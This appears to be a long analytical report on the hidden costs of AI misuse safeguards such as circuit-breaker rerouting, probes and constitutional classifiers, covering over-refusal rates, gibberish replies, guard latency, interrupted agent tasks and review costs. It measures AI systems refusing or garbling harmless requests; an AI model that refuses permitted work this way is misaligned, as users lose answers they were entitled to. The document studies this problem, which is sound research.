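Llama's refusal rate almost tripled, rising by 4.0 percentage points. The unpaired formula gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 6.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The rise would also be significant in a paired test. The two versions of Llama refused at most 42 different requests between them, and a net rise of 20 refusals is significant even if the two versions had no refusals in common.

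Mistral's rise of 1.4 points could be due to chance, since its confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.6 points to a rise of 3.4. In a paired test, the rise would be significant only if the rerouted model still refused at least nine of the ten requests that the original model had refused. Without pairing, the researchers would have needed about 2,100 requests for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise of 1.4 points.

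Llama's increase is about ten times the 0.38 points that Anthropic's 2025 classifiers added on Claude.ai. But those classifiers screened only for chemical weapons, while the rerouting data covered many kinds of harm. The WildChat sample may also understate how often the rerouted model refuses harmless requests, because leaving out toxic requests probably removed some harmless ones that mention violence or sex, which a rerouted model seems more likely to refuse.

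### The comparison with other models

Zou and colleagues acknowledge the increase but argue that the rates are still considerably lower than those of models with more refusal training, such as Claude 3 Opus, which refused 20.6% of these requests. That comparison helps someone choose between finished models, but a developer deciding whether to reroute an existing model needs to know how much rerouting changes that model's refusal rate. For Llama, it added 40 refusals per 1,000 requests.

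Opus may also refuse requests for reasons that have little to do with misuse, such as copyright, so its refusal rate isn't a natural standard for how many refusals a misuse safeguard should cause.

The adversarially trained Mistral is a more relevant comparison because it represents a competing defence, in which developers train a model to withstand examples of attacks. It refused three times as many harmless requests as the rerouted Mistral, and attacks on it succeeded 31.7% of the time on average, compared with 9.8% for the rerouted model. Its refusal rate on harmless requests was 8.6 percentage points higher than the original Mistral's, but adversarial training may not account for the whole gap, because the two models also had different earlier fine-tuning.

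### Counting refusals and gibberish

For ordinary models, Zou and colleagues counted refusals by searching each reply for typical refusal phrases. This method is reasonable for ordinary refusals. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), a paper on how training methods affect refusal, cites work by Cao and colleagues (2025) in which a phrase search closely matched the judgments of three human annotators. A classifier that looks for harmful content would miss unnecessary refusals, because it would correctly label them as safe.

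A rerouted model can also fail by producing gibberish, which contains no refusal phrase. For rerouted models, Zou and colleagues therefore added a perplexity score, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. If that model gives the *n* tokens of a reply the probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>n</sub>, then:

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>n</sub>) ÷ *n*)

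If a model assigns every token in a reply a probability of 1 in 20, the reply's perplexity is 20. Random syllables score much higher than normal prose because each one is hard to predict. But a reply that keeps repeating the same phrase can score low because repetition is easy to predict, so a perplexity check may miss some broken replies. It may also flag strange but legitimate text.

The researchers didn't apply the perplexity check to the original models, so the "before" and "after" figures come from slightly different methods. Any normal replies that the check flagged by mistake would have inflated the increase. Counting gibberish as a failure is still right, because it is as useless to a user as a refusal. The appendix doesn't separate Llama's 31 failures into refusals and gibberish.

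### What a broken reply costs the user

A refusal is usually short and easy to recognise, so the user can rephrase the question or try another model. A broken reply looks like a technical fault, so the user may resend the request. The user may also read several sensible sentences before noticing that the rest is nonsense. A program that receives the reply may pass the nonsense on to the next step.

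A broken reply can also use more compute than a refusal. If a refusal takes 30 tokens and a broken reply runs to a limit of 1,000 (both figures are invented), the broken reply takes about 33 times as much compute to generate.

The gibberish arises because the rerouting loss doesn't specify where harmful activations should go. Zou and colleagues suggested steering them towards a refusal, or towards the marker that ends a reply, but left both ideas to future work. They also suggested detecting the breakdown with a probe, then stopping the reply and showing the user a clear message. For reasoning models, Lu and colleagues used written rules to detect gibberish and replace it with a refusal. Either method would give the user a better explanation, but a harmless question that triggered the gibberish would still go unanswered.

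In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) introduced a separate measure of broken replies, the Benign Garble Rate, which is the share of replies to harmless prompts that an automatic detector classifies as gibberish. They tested models with circuit breakers on 1,320 prompts from OR-Bench Hard, a difficult subset of OR-Bench. Llama-3-8B replied with gibberish to 77% of the prompts, and Mistral-7B to 22.1%.

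Because 77% of the rerouted Llama's replies were broken, a phrase search could have found refusals in at most the other 23%. If the original model refused more often than that, the rerouted one would look more willing to answer. The 77% figure calls for some caution because Wertheizer and colleagues were promoting a competing method and chose prompts that models find difficult. Zou and colleagues found that refusals and gibberish together made up only 6.2% of replies on WildChat, so frequent breakdowns seem to be limited to requests that resemble harmful ones.

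### Probes set to the same refusal rate

Zou and colleagues also asked how much protection a probe could provide for the same number of refusals. They trained a linear probe and a small two-layer neural network probe on the same harmful and harmless examples as the rerouted models. If either probe scored any token of a reply above its threshold, the system stopped the reply and showed a refusal message.

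The researchers set the thresholds so that each model refused about as many WildChat requests as its rerouted version. They then measured how often harmful requests succeeded, averaged over plain requests and four kinds of attack.

| | Mistral-7B: WildChat refusals | Mistral-7B: attack success | Llama-3-8B: WildChat refusals | Llama-3-8B: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.0% | 80.6% | 2.2% | 32.6% |
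| With linear probe | 3.6% | 19.0% | 6.2% | 9.0% |
| With neural-network probe | 3.6% | 14.3% | 6.2% | 6.8% |
| Rerouted | 3.4% | 11.2% | 6.2% | 3.1% |

The refusal rates of 3.6% and 3.4% differ by only one request in 500. At these rates, rerouting stopped more attacks on average than the better probe. Its advantage was modest for Mistral, where the probe did better in two of the five tests. For Llama, about twice as many attacks got past the probe as past rerouting.

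Zou and colleagues point out that the attackers also didn't know about the probes and didn't try to fool them. The comparison therefore probably makes the probes look better than they are. But the probes were simple and stopped a reply after a single high-scoring token. In later experiments, Anthropic found that smoothing scores across tokens made probes more robust, so a better probe might have narrowed the gap.

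Even at equal refusal rates, rerouting has drawbacks that the probe avoids. The probe can't lower benchmark scores or produce gibberish, and every reply it stops ends in a clear message. A developer who finds 6.2% too high can quickly raise the probe's threshold, but would have to retrain a rerouted model to change its balance.

Researchers can also compare methods that refuse similar shares of harmful requests. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, did this for a safeguard that edits a small part of a model's weights. In their crime-related tests on Gemma-3-4B, the model refused 90.8% of harmful requests and 2.8% of harmless ones with the weight edit. When they instead added a refusal direction to its activations at run time, it refused 90.2% of harmful requests and 68% of harmless ones. They didn't test rerouting, but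 their results show that a method's refusal rate on harmful requests is a poor guide to how often it refuses harmless ones.

### Harmless requests that look harmful

Most WildChat requests are far from the boundary between harmless and harmful. Tests of exaggerated refusal focus on requests near that boundary, such as a question about how methamphetamine harms the body. XSTest is a standard test of this kind, but Zou and colleagues included it in the retain set. A good XSTest score for their models therefore partly reflects training to preserve their answers to XSTest prompts.

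In *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, Yousefpour and colleagues tested the two released models trained with representation rerouting on XSTest and on WildJailbreak-Benign, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful. They used GPT-4 to judge whether the models complied.

| Model | XSTest, before and after | WildJailbreak-Benign, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 85.1%, 85.8% | 92.0%, 52.4% |
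| Mistral-7B | 85.8%, 86.2% | 100%, 82.0% |

Rerouting appears to have no downside on XSTest, but Llama failed on almost half of the WildJailbreak-Benign prompts after rerouting. Judging from the percentages, WildJailbreak-Benign had 250 prompts, so Llama complied with 99 fewer than before and Mistral with 45 fewer. Both drops are far too large to be due to chance.

Yousefpour and colleagues also trained their own rerouted versions on different data and measured much smaller drops, to 89.2% for Llama and 97.6% for Mistral. Better training data may explain the difference, but their data included harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, so the WildJailbreak test was no more independent for their models than XSTest was for the released ones.

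*Breaking Circuit Breakers*, a post about the method's weaknesses published within days of the original release, reports that refusals of harmless OR-Bench prompts rose from 4% to 38.5%, or 34.5 points. This is compatible with the WildChat result. If all of Llama's extra WildChat refusals came from requests like those in OR-Bench, such requests would make up about 12% of the sample (4.0 ÷ 34.5). The share could be much higher for people whose work often involves drugs, crime or security, and so could their refusal rate.

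### The price of protecting longer conversations

Zou and colleagues concentrated on single-turn conversations. Lu and colleagues added harmful material from longer conversations when training some of their models. They measured refusals on four sets of harmless prompts that look suspicious: XSTest, OKTest, OR-Bench and PHTest. The table gives the average of the four refusal rates.

| Model | Original | Rerouted with single-turn material | Rerouted with multi-turn material added |
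|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 9.4% | 17.1% | 34.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% | 24.5% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 12.4% | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.8% | Not reported | 47.8% |

The middle column is closest to the 2024 method, and even there refusals rose by 50% to 100%. The added material cut the success rate of one multi-turn attack on Llama from 36.5% to 16.5%, but it also doubled Llama's refusals of harmless prompts. The largest model had the lowest refusal rate before training and the highest afterwards, so these results don't suggest that larger models avoid the problem.

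Lu and colleagues also tested Llama after every 100 training steps. Attack success fell steadily during training, and refusals of harmless prompts rose. A developer can therefore reduce these refusals by stopping training early, but the model will be less protected against attacks.

All four collections consist of single prompts, even though the added training material came from conversations. So they don't measure how often rerouting breaks a harmless conversation after several turns, such as a novelist's discussion of a murder plot. Earlier messages stay in the model's input and could affect every later answer, so the single-prompt rates may be a poor guide to longer conversations.

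### Later variants of rerouting

Several teams have tried to reduce these refusals by training with a clearer boundary between harmful and harmless activations. Simko and colleagues point out that the original loss does nothing to separate the two. If a harmless question about poisons lies close to the harmful examples and the retain set contains nothing similar, training can move that question's activations too. Lu and colleagues' plots of Llama's activations show this kind of overlap between harmless and harmful examples.

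Lu and colleagues first added borderline harmless questions and good answers to the retain set. For Llama, refusals on OR-Bench fell from 36% to 11.7%, with no loss of protection against the attacks they tested. The added questions came from the same source as OR-Bench, so the other collections are a better check. On one of these, PHTest, refusals fell from 52% to 35.3%.

The full method, X-Boundary, also separates the activations for borderline questions from those for refusals. This lowered the refusal rate on PHTest to 28.7%, still about twice the original model's 13.7%, and returned the rate on OR-Bench to the original 8%. Much of the increase in refusals after rerouting therefore seems to come from the choice of examples and loss function.

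Simko and colleagues' variant adds a term that separates harmless activations from harmful ones, and they reported that it didn't compromise standard performance. Wertheizer and colleagues got much worse results for the method on Mistral, where it produced gibberish on 33.6% of the OR-Bench Hard prompts, raised refusals by 17.6 points and lowered the MT-Bench score by 2.36 points out of 10. RepBend raised refusals by 9.2 points in the same comparison.

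Yousefpour and colleagues found that their method, RepBend, reduced compliance with benign prompts much more in one model than in another. On WildJailbreak-Benign, compliance fell from 98.8% to 82.8% for Gemma 2 2B, but only from 100% to 99.6% for Qwen2.5-14B. They used the same layers and loss weights for both models and tuned only the learning rate and the number of training steps.

AnchorRep, a method from Wertheizer and colleagues, pushes a model's activations on harmful prompts away from those of a second, unchanged model. They detected no gibberish from any of five models, and OR-Bench refusals rose by at most 7.7 points. They also trained on harmless XSTest prompts, but used XSTest only as a secondary check and tested for unnecessary refusals on another collection, FalseReject. On FalseReject, refusals fell for three models, rose by one point for a fourth and rose by 12.8 points for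 Vicuna-7B.

### Agents and lost tool calls

An agent acts by making tool calls, which are structured commands for actions such as sending an email or opening a web page. A refusal can leave a task unfinished, and a garbled call may cause an error in another program.

Zou and colleagues' rerouted agent kept its score on a general test of function calling, probably in part because its retain set included ordinary function calls. They tested safety with 100 harmful requests, including one to email a woman that she had won a $10 million lottery and had to reply to claim it. A real lottery operator might send almost the same email. Neither test measures how often the agent would refuse to send the legitimate version.

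*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) gives figures for a related method, which adds a refusal direction to a model's activations while the model runs. At the strongest setting that left the models coherent, the method removed 82% to 90% of harmless tool calls by Mistral, Gemma and Llama models. These figures don't apply directly to rerouting, which uses a retain set to protect harmless behaviour.

The experiments in *Behavior Beyond Text* show how a safeguard can appear to work by stopping an agent from doing much at all. As a hypothetical example, if a safeguard removed 85 of an agent's 100 unsafe calls and 85 of its 100 harmless ones, unsafe calls would fall by 85%, but half of the remaining calls would be unsafe. None of the paper's three interventions brought the unsafe share of calls below 50% while the model still called a tool on more than a tenth of prompts. The experiments only generated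 single calls without carrying them out, so they don't show how losing a harmless call partway through a longer task would affect the rest of it.

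## Costs that the published numbers leave out

The headline figures for safeguards cover compute, refusals and benchmark scores. They leave out the longer waits users may face, the long tasks agents may have to abandon, and what developers pay for testing, retraining and staff. Other published data are enough to estimate several of these.

### Delay

Sharma and colleagues list a short delay among their requirements, but they don't include a measurement of it in their main results. The 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues gives no delay figure either.

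Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ADTGuard*, built and timed a guard that, like Anthropic's probe, takes the guarded model's own activations as input. It holds back each token until it has scored it. They ran Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion weights, with and without the guard, using the same prompts and processors. The guard scored every token but never stopped a reply, so both runs produced the same text and any extra time came from the guard.

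| | Without guard | With guard | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | 103.5 ms | 127.2 ms | 23% |
| Time per later token | 18.8 ms | 21.1 ms | 12% |
| Whole reply of 1,024 tokens | 19.3 s | 21.7 s | 12% |

The guard has about 16 million trainable weights, 0.2% as many as the model it protects, yet it made replies take 12% longer. A small compute overhead therefore doesn't guarantee a small delay, probably because each operation on a graphics processor takes time to start, however little it computes. Wei and colleagues also ran the model and the guard one after the other, so a production system could probably reduce the delay by overlapping them. Anthropic's linear probe is simpler and should add less delay.

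A guard can also score one token while the guarded model writes the next. This adds delay only if the guard is slower than the model. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) expresses this as the ratio of the guard's decision time to the guarded model's time per token. If the ratio is below 1, the guard decides before the next token arrives. A guard that keeps up with a large, slow model may therefore delay a small, fast one.

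*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a guard of this kind with 0.8 billion weights. It reports a time of 0.37 milliseconds per token per reply when the guard checks 64 replies at once. That figure is a step of 23.7 milliseconds divided by 64, so it measures processor use, and each user still waits the full 23.7 milliseconds for a verdict. If the guard checked a model that writes a token every 18.8 milliseconds, like the one in the table, it would fall behind by 4.9 milliseconds per token, or about five seconds over 1,024 tokens. This comparison is rough because the two teams used different processors, and a guard can catch up by scoring several tokens in one step.

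Checking less often also saves time. *SentGuard* (2026) presents a guard that checks one sentence at a time and takes 36 milliseconds per check. The paper gives formulas for the total time of a reply with *N* tokens and *M* sentences, when the guarded model writes *v* tokens per second and each check takes *D* seconds. The last two columns show the results for the paper's average reply of 160 tokens in 16 short sentences, at two writing speeds chosen for illustration.

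| When the guard checks | Total time | 50 tokens per second | 400 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | *N*/*v* | 3.20 s | 0.40 s |
| Once, after the whole reply | *N*/*v* + *D* | 3.24 s | 0.44 s |
| After each sentence, while the model waits | *N*/*v* + *MD* | 3.78 s | 0.98 s |
| After each sentence, while the model writes the next | *N*/*v* + (*M* − 1) × max(0, *D* − *N*/*Mv*) + *D* | 3.24 s | 0.60 s |

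At 50 tokens per second, running the guard's checks while the model writes removes almost all of the delay. At 400 tokens per second, the model finishes a sentence in 25 milliseconds and has to wait for the guard, so the reply takes 50% longer than with no guard, even with the checks running during writing. Checking once at the end adds the least total time, but the user either sees nothing until the reply is complete or sees unchecked text.

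Published times for a given guard also vary widely with the test setup. The next table compares the times reported in *RealGuard* (2026), *BabelSafe* (2026) and *Paved with True Intents* (2026), in milliseconds per check.

| Guard model | *RealGuard* | *BabelSafe*, range over test sets | *Paved with True Intents* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 29 | 91–147 | |
| Llama Guard 4-12B | 62 | 161–955 | 7.4 |
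| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 64 | 287–371 | |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 792 | | 32 |

The figures in the last column are low because the researchers submitted all the test prompts as one batch and reported the time per prompt. A user who sends a single request would wait much longer than 7.4 milliseconds.

Longer prompts also add latency. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) sets a target of under 100 milliseconds for 90% of guard calls and reports meeting it, excluding network time, with inputs of up to 4,096 tokens. The average Claude.ai input in the 2025 sample was almost five times that length. A guard that gives a one-word verdict spends nearly all its time processing the input, so a long conversation could take it well past 100 milliseconds unless most of the text is already cached.

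A median delay, like an average, can hide the slowest replies. Anthropic's 2026 cascade sent 5.5% of traffic to its second classifier, so the median would not reflect the delay from the second check, and the 95th percentile would barely include it. *Protect* (2025) is more informative because it reports the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles of its guard's delay as well as the median, which is 65 milliseconds for text. Fallback adds a further wait. When the classifier stops a request before any output, the time before a streamed reply begins includes the declined attempt, according to Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback*.

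A developer could measure these delays with Wei and colleagues' method of paired runs, at the service's usual number of simultaneous users. The results should give percentiles for the time to first token and the time per later token, with separate figures for replies that needed a second check. A rerouted model adds no step that could delay a reply, so timing it matters mainly if its replies become longer.

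### Long tasks

An agent may call a model hundreds of times to finish one task. If the classifier stops each call with probability *f*, independently of the others, the chance that it stops at least one of *n* calls is 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>, the same formula used for sessions.

| Calls in the task | *f* = 0.05% | *f* = 0.38% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | 7% |
| 200 | 10% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 98% |

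The left column uses Anthropic's 2026 flag rate, which is measured per query. The right column assumes that 0.38% of calls trigger a stop. Anthropic's 0.38 figure is an increase measured per conversation, so the 53% is not a forecast for the 2025 system.

Flags are unlikely to be independent in practice, because each call in a task usually includes the earlier messages and files. Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* tells developers that continuing without removing or rephrasing the flagged turn "will result in continued refusals". If an affected task has *m* flags on average, the share of tasks with any flag is:

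share of tasks affected = *n* × *f* ÷ *m*

If a task makes 200 calls and 0.05% of calls are flagged, about 10% of tasks are flagged at least once when flags are independent. If flags cluster so that each affected task gets ten, only 1% of tasks are affected, but those tasks are much harder to finish.

Flags also cluster by type of work. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* warns that encoded text and git commit hashes (the long codes that identify versions of a program) can set off the company's weapons filters. Programming agents encounter such codes constantly. If each of a team's calls had a 1% chance of being flagged (an invented figure), independently of the others, 87% of its 200-call tasks would be stopped at least once.

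How much a stop wastes depends on whether the agent saves its progress. If it does, it may lose a single call. If it has to start again after every stop, the expected number of calls needed to finish is:

((1 − *f*)<sup>−*n*</sup> − 1) ÷ *f*

If an agent has to start over each time the classifier stops it, a 200-call task takes an average of about 210 calls at a stop rate of 0.05% per call (5% more) and about 300 at 0.38% (50% more). Both figures assume that each attempt is independent of the last. If the task requires the file that triggered the classifier, every attempt may stop at the same place.

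Anthropic charges for the partial output when a classifier interrupts a reply, and tells customers to discard that text. Switching to a fallback model costs more, because that model can't use the first model's stored copy of the conversation. At Anthropic's 2024 caching prices, storing text cost 12.5 times as much as reusing it. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* describes a refund for the difference, which isn't available for Claude Haiku 5.5. The refund is automatic with Anthropic's own fallback tools, but customers who write their own retry must claim it within five minutes. Some retries also repeat tool calls that the first model had already completed, and customers pay for those calls again.

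A flagged conversation stays on the weaker fallback model, for about an hour with Anthropic's server-side fallback, so that model's share of calls can be far higher than the flag rate. If each 200-call task is one conversation that finishes within that hour, and each call independently has a 0.05% chance of being flagged, the weaker model would handle about 4.9% of all calls, almost 100 times the flag rate.

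Developers could measure the work lost when safeguards interrupt tasks by reporting results per task as well as per query. These results would include the share of tasks interrupted at least once, the share that users never finish, and the tokens and minutes spent on abandoned work. Developers should report short chats and long agent tasks separately.

### Several classifiers at once

Anthropic's developer guide lists five categories of refusal: cybersecurity, biology, frontier AI development, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and other harms. The 0.05% figure covers only the 2025 weapons classifiers, so it doesn't show how often a full set of classifiers would block a request.

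The total flag rate of several classifiers is between the highest individual rate and the sum of the rates. If five classifiers each flagged 0.05% of calls (an assumed rate), together they would flag between 0.05% of calls, if they all flagged the same ones, and 0.25%, if they never overlapped. A 200-call task would then have a 10% to 39% chance of at least one stop, assuming calls are independent. Classifiers for unrelated subjects probably overlap little, which would put the total near the high end.

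Five probes on the same activations, one for each of five subjects, would still add almost no compute, but five separate second-stage classifiers might each have to read a long conversation. If each cascade had an overhead of 1%, the total would be 5%. A developer could reduce this by training one second-stage classifier to cover all five subjects, since it would read each escalated exchange only once.

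If five classifiers run at the same time, the user waits for the slowest one. Suppose that each takes more than 100 milliseconds on 10% of requests, independently of the others. Then 41% of requests (1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>) will wait more than 100 milliseconds for the classifiers, so the system misses a 90th-percentile target that every classifier meets.

The fallback model may have its own classifiers, so a request can be refused twice. Anthropic tells customers that they will also receive the original refusal if the fallback model is overloaded or over its usage limit. A test with little traffic would not reveal this problem.

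To measure the combined effect, a developer can record every classifier's verdict on each request, even after one has flagged it. The developer can then calculate the share of requests that the whole set stops and, for each classifier, the share that it alone stops. The second figure is the additional share that would get through without that classifier.

### Building and maintaining a safeguard

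Anthropic's first programme of human testing paid out $95,000, including almost $3,000 for surveys about how long participants had worked. They worked an estimated 4,720 hours, which puts the average pay at about $20 an hour. The rate is low partly because most of the money went to people who succeeded in getting harmful answers. The $95,000 excludes Anthropic's staff time and the cost of handling 113 reports.

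Cunningham and colleagues don't give the total payments for later programmes. They count about 1.7 million attack queries across the four systems in their paper. If answering each query cost 6.7 cents, the average for a Claude.ai exchange in the 2025 sample at list prices, the model's replies alone would have cost about $113,000. The real figure could be much higher or lower, because attacks differ in length and two of the systems guarded the more expensive Opus 4.

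Staff probably cost more than the rewards paid to testers. The 2026 paper credits 14 people with work on the infrastructure for the probes and classifiers. If each spent three months on it at $25,000 a month (both figures are invented), their work cost about $1 million, 11 times what the first testing programme paid out.

The final training run can be a small part of the expense. Lenin and colleagues trained the English version of HaloGuard 2.0 in about 5.6 hours on two processors. Before that, they needed 584,575 labelled replies, mostly from other language models, and a review of the first version's mistakes. In one failed experiment, they relabelled 19,033 borderline replies as safe. This halved the false-positive rate but lowered recall by 17 points, meaning the guard missed many more harmful replies. They also still attack the guard every week to find new weaknesses.

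Sharma and colleagues' classifiers needed a similar cycle. After language models wrote the examples, the researchers removed accidental refusals, translated the text and added known kinds of attack. In preliminary experiments, they reduced false positives by finding harmless topics that the classifier often blocked, adding them to the rules and retraining it. Each improvement requires more data, training and testing.

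Each new guarded model also needs a new probe and new thresholds. A separate classifier that processes only text may need fewer changes. Rerouting must be redone for every new model, including the checks for lost abilities and broken replies.

The software around a classifier also needs testing. During the 2025 programme, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the result came from a software error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had been triggered. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that reliable infrastructure is a security requirement. A classifier budget should therefore include testing the complete system after each software update.

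### Reviewers, verification and outside engineers

Someone has to look at flagged requests if a developer wants to know how many are mistakes or to act against dangerous users. The number of full-time reviewers needed is:

reviewers = *Q* × *f* × *s* × *t* ÷ *h*

The number of human reviewers needed depends on the number of queries per day, the flag rate, the share of flags that people review, the time per review and the hours each reviewer works per day. With 100 million queries a day (an invented figure), a flag rate of 0.05% gives 50,000 flags. If each review takes three minutes and each reviewer spends six hours a day reviewing, checking every flag would take 417 people, and checking 1% would take about four. Weapons classifiers may need reviewers with scientific training, who are expensive and hard to find.

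Appeals and verification take further time. Applicants have to prove who they are, and a laboratory may have to postpone work while it waits. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* invites users to report mistaken blocks, but it does not give the number of applications to the company's verification programmes or the number of staff who handle them. Developers could publish the number of appeals and applications, the share they approve, and the median and 95th-percentile waiting times.

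Other organizations do some of the engineering work. Anthropic advised Sonnet 4.5 customers to write software that detects a block, retries the request on Sonnet 4 and logs false positives. The UK's AI Security Institute added a setting for fallback models to Inspect, its tool for testing language models. As a hypothetical example, if 10,000 customers each spent two working days on such changes, the total would be 20,000 working days, none of which would appear in Anthropic's inference overhead.

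### Users who rephrase, switch model or leave

A flag rate counts only the requests that people still send. Anthropic advised Sonnet 4.5 customers to avoid biology-related content where possible and to use the older Sonnet 4 when the filters blocked a request. If customers follow this advice, Sonnet 4.5's flag rate falls even though the classifier is no more accurate.

Users leaving can have a large effect because false positives fall mostly on a few people. As an invented example, suppose a service has 1,000 users who each send 100 queries a month. Ten of them are biologists, and the service flags 10% of their queries. It flags 0.01% of everyone else's.

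| | Users | Flags per month | Overall flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone leaves | 1,000 | 110 | 0.110% |
| After five biologists leave | 995 | 60 | 0.060% |
| After all ten leave | 990 | 10 | 0.010% |

If every biologist left the service, the published rate could fall by 91% without any change to the classifier. Rephrasing affects the rate less predictably. Someone who gets an answer only on the fourth try adds three flags, while someone who learns to avoid a subject adds none.

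A shadow deployment can't measure these reactions. The most direct experiment would be to switch the classifier off for a random group of users, but that would be hard to justify for weapons-related requests. A safer method is to compare users whose requests score just above the threshold with users whose requests score just below it. Their requests are nearly alike, but only those above the threshold are refused. The developer can count how many people in each group rephrase the question, choose another model or return within 30 days, without letting any additional requests through.

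This comparison needs a lot of traffic. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the return rate from 80% to 75%, the developer would need about 1,100 people in each group. At 500 flags per million queries, and assuming 5% of flags are close enough to the threshold, that would take about 44 million queries, or more if some people were flagged more than once.

### Fixed costs and costs that grow with use

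| Cost | What makes it grow |
|---|---|
| Writing the rules, producing data, first training | Changes to the rules |
| Paid attacks and tests of the complete system | New versions of the safeguard |
| New probes, thresholds or rerouting | New guarded models |
| Inference and processor capacity | Requests and their length |
| Delay | Requests, especially those that need a second check |
| Review, appeals and lost work | Flags |
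| Verification | Applicants |
| Software changes by customers | Customers and new models |

The inference overhead captures only one of these rows. If *B* is the yearly cost of building and maintaining the safeguard, *Q* the number of requests per year and *v* the running cost per request, the cost per request is:

*B* ÷ *Q* + *v*

Suppose that building and maintaining a safeguard costs $1.5 million a year (an invented figure) and running it costs 0.067 cents per request, which is 1% of the cost of the average exchange in the 2025 sample. At 10 billion requests a year, building and maintenance add 0.015 cents per request. At 100 million, they add 1.5 cents, and the safeguard's total cost is about 23% of the cost of the guarded model itself. Running costs equal building and maintenance costs at about 2.2 billion requests a year. A 1% overhead may therefore be a fairly accurate estimate for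 a large developer but much too low for a small one, unless the small developer can use a ready-made classifier.

### Benefits missing from the same figures

Most cost reports also leave out the harm that a safeguard prevents. A count of blocked requests doesn't measure it, because many of the people who sent them meant no harm, and others could have found the information elsewhere.

Sharma and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of one benefit of safeguards. They assume that a dangerous project has many steps, all of which must succeed. They put the chance of success at each step at 95% with detailed help from an unguarded language model and 50% with half the detail. Based on their most successful tester, they assume that an attacker gets full detail from the guarded model 60% of the time and half the detail 40% of the time. The average chance of success per step is then 0.6 × 95%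 + 0.4 × 50%, or 77%.

For a project with 50 steps, the chance of completing all of them falls by a factor of (0.95 ÷ 0.77)<sup>50</sup>, or about 36,000. The researchers simulated the process, took the median, and reported a factor of about 100,000. For five steps, the same formula gives a factor of 2.9.

The model assumes that an attacker gets one attempt at each step, which greatly affects its results. If every step allowed a second, independent attempt, the chance of success per step would be 99.75% without the safeguard and 94.7% with it. The safeguard would then reduce the chance of completing all 50 steps by a factor of about 13, not 36,000. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers could recover from some errors, and they call the model illustrative. The model supports the idea that small obstacles add up over a long project, but not any particular estimate of harm prevented.

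A developer can calculate how much harm a safeguard would have to prevent to justify its cost. For example, if a safeguard costs $100 million a year and the disaster it guards against would cost $1 trillion (both figures are invented), it pays for itself if it lowers the yearly probability of that disaster by 0.01 percentage points. Experts may disagree about whether the safeguard achieves that reduction, but they would be judging it against the same threshold.

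Safeguards can also make a release possible, as Fable 5's broad classifiers apparently did. Each mistaken fallback is a loss if the developer would otherwise have released Fable 5 without safeguards, but each useful answer is a gain if it would not have released the model publicly at all. A developer should state which alternative it would have chosen and by how much the safeguards delayed or advanced the launch.

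### A reporting template

The template below contains figures for the production version of Anthropic's 2026 classifiers and the rerouted Llama-3-8B from 2024. "Gap" marks information that a buyer would still have to ask for. To fill these gaps, a developer can time paired runs in a day and review a few hundred flags in a week, but estimating the number of lost users or the harm prevented would take much longer.

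| Item to report | Constitutional Classifiers++ | Rerouted Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Many categories |
| Traffic and date | Claude Sonnet 4.5 production traffic, December 2025 | 500 WildChat requests, 2024 |
| Inference overhead | About 1%, estimated for Opus 4 traffic | None per token |
| Share sent to a second check | 5.5% | Does not apply |
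| Delay: median, 95th and 99th percentiles | Gap | No added step; reply length is a gap |
| Requests stopped | 0.05% of queries, rightly or wrongly | 6.2% refused or broken, up from 2.2% |
| Share of flags that were mistakes | Gap | Nearly all, since the sample excluded toxic requests |
| Rate in the worst-affected field | Gap | Gap for real users; 77% gibberish on OR-Bench Hard |
| 200-call tasks with at least one stop | Gap; 10% if flags are independent | Gap |
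| Combined rate with other classifiers | Gap | Does not apply |
| Change in abilities | None when no classifier fires | MMLU −0.6 points, HellaSwag −1.8 |
| Protection at this setting | One serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attack queries | 3.1% of harmful requests succeeded, averaged over plain requests and four attacks |
| Building cost | Gap | 20 minutes of training on one processor; data and staff are gaps |
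| Paid human testing | 1,736 hours, rewards up to $35,000; total is a gap | Gap |
| Work for each new model | New probe and thresholds; cost is a gap | New rerouting and tests; cost is a gap |
| Review, appeals and verification | Gap | Gap |
| Users who rephrased, switched or left | Gap | Gap |
| Harm prevented and effect on release | Gap | Gap |
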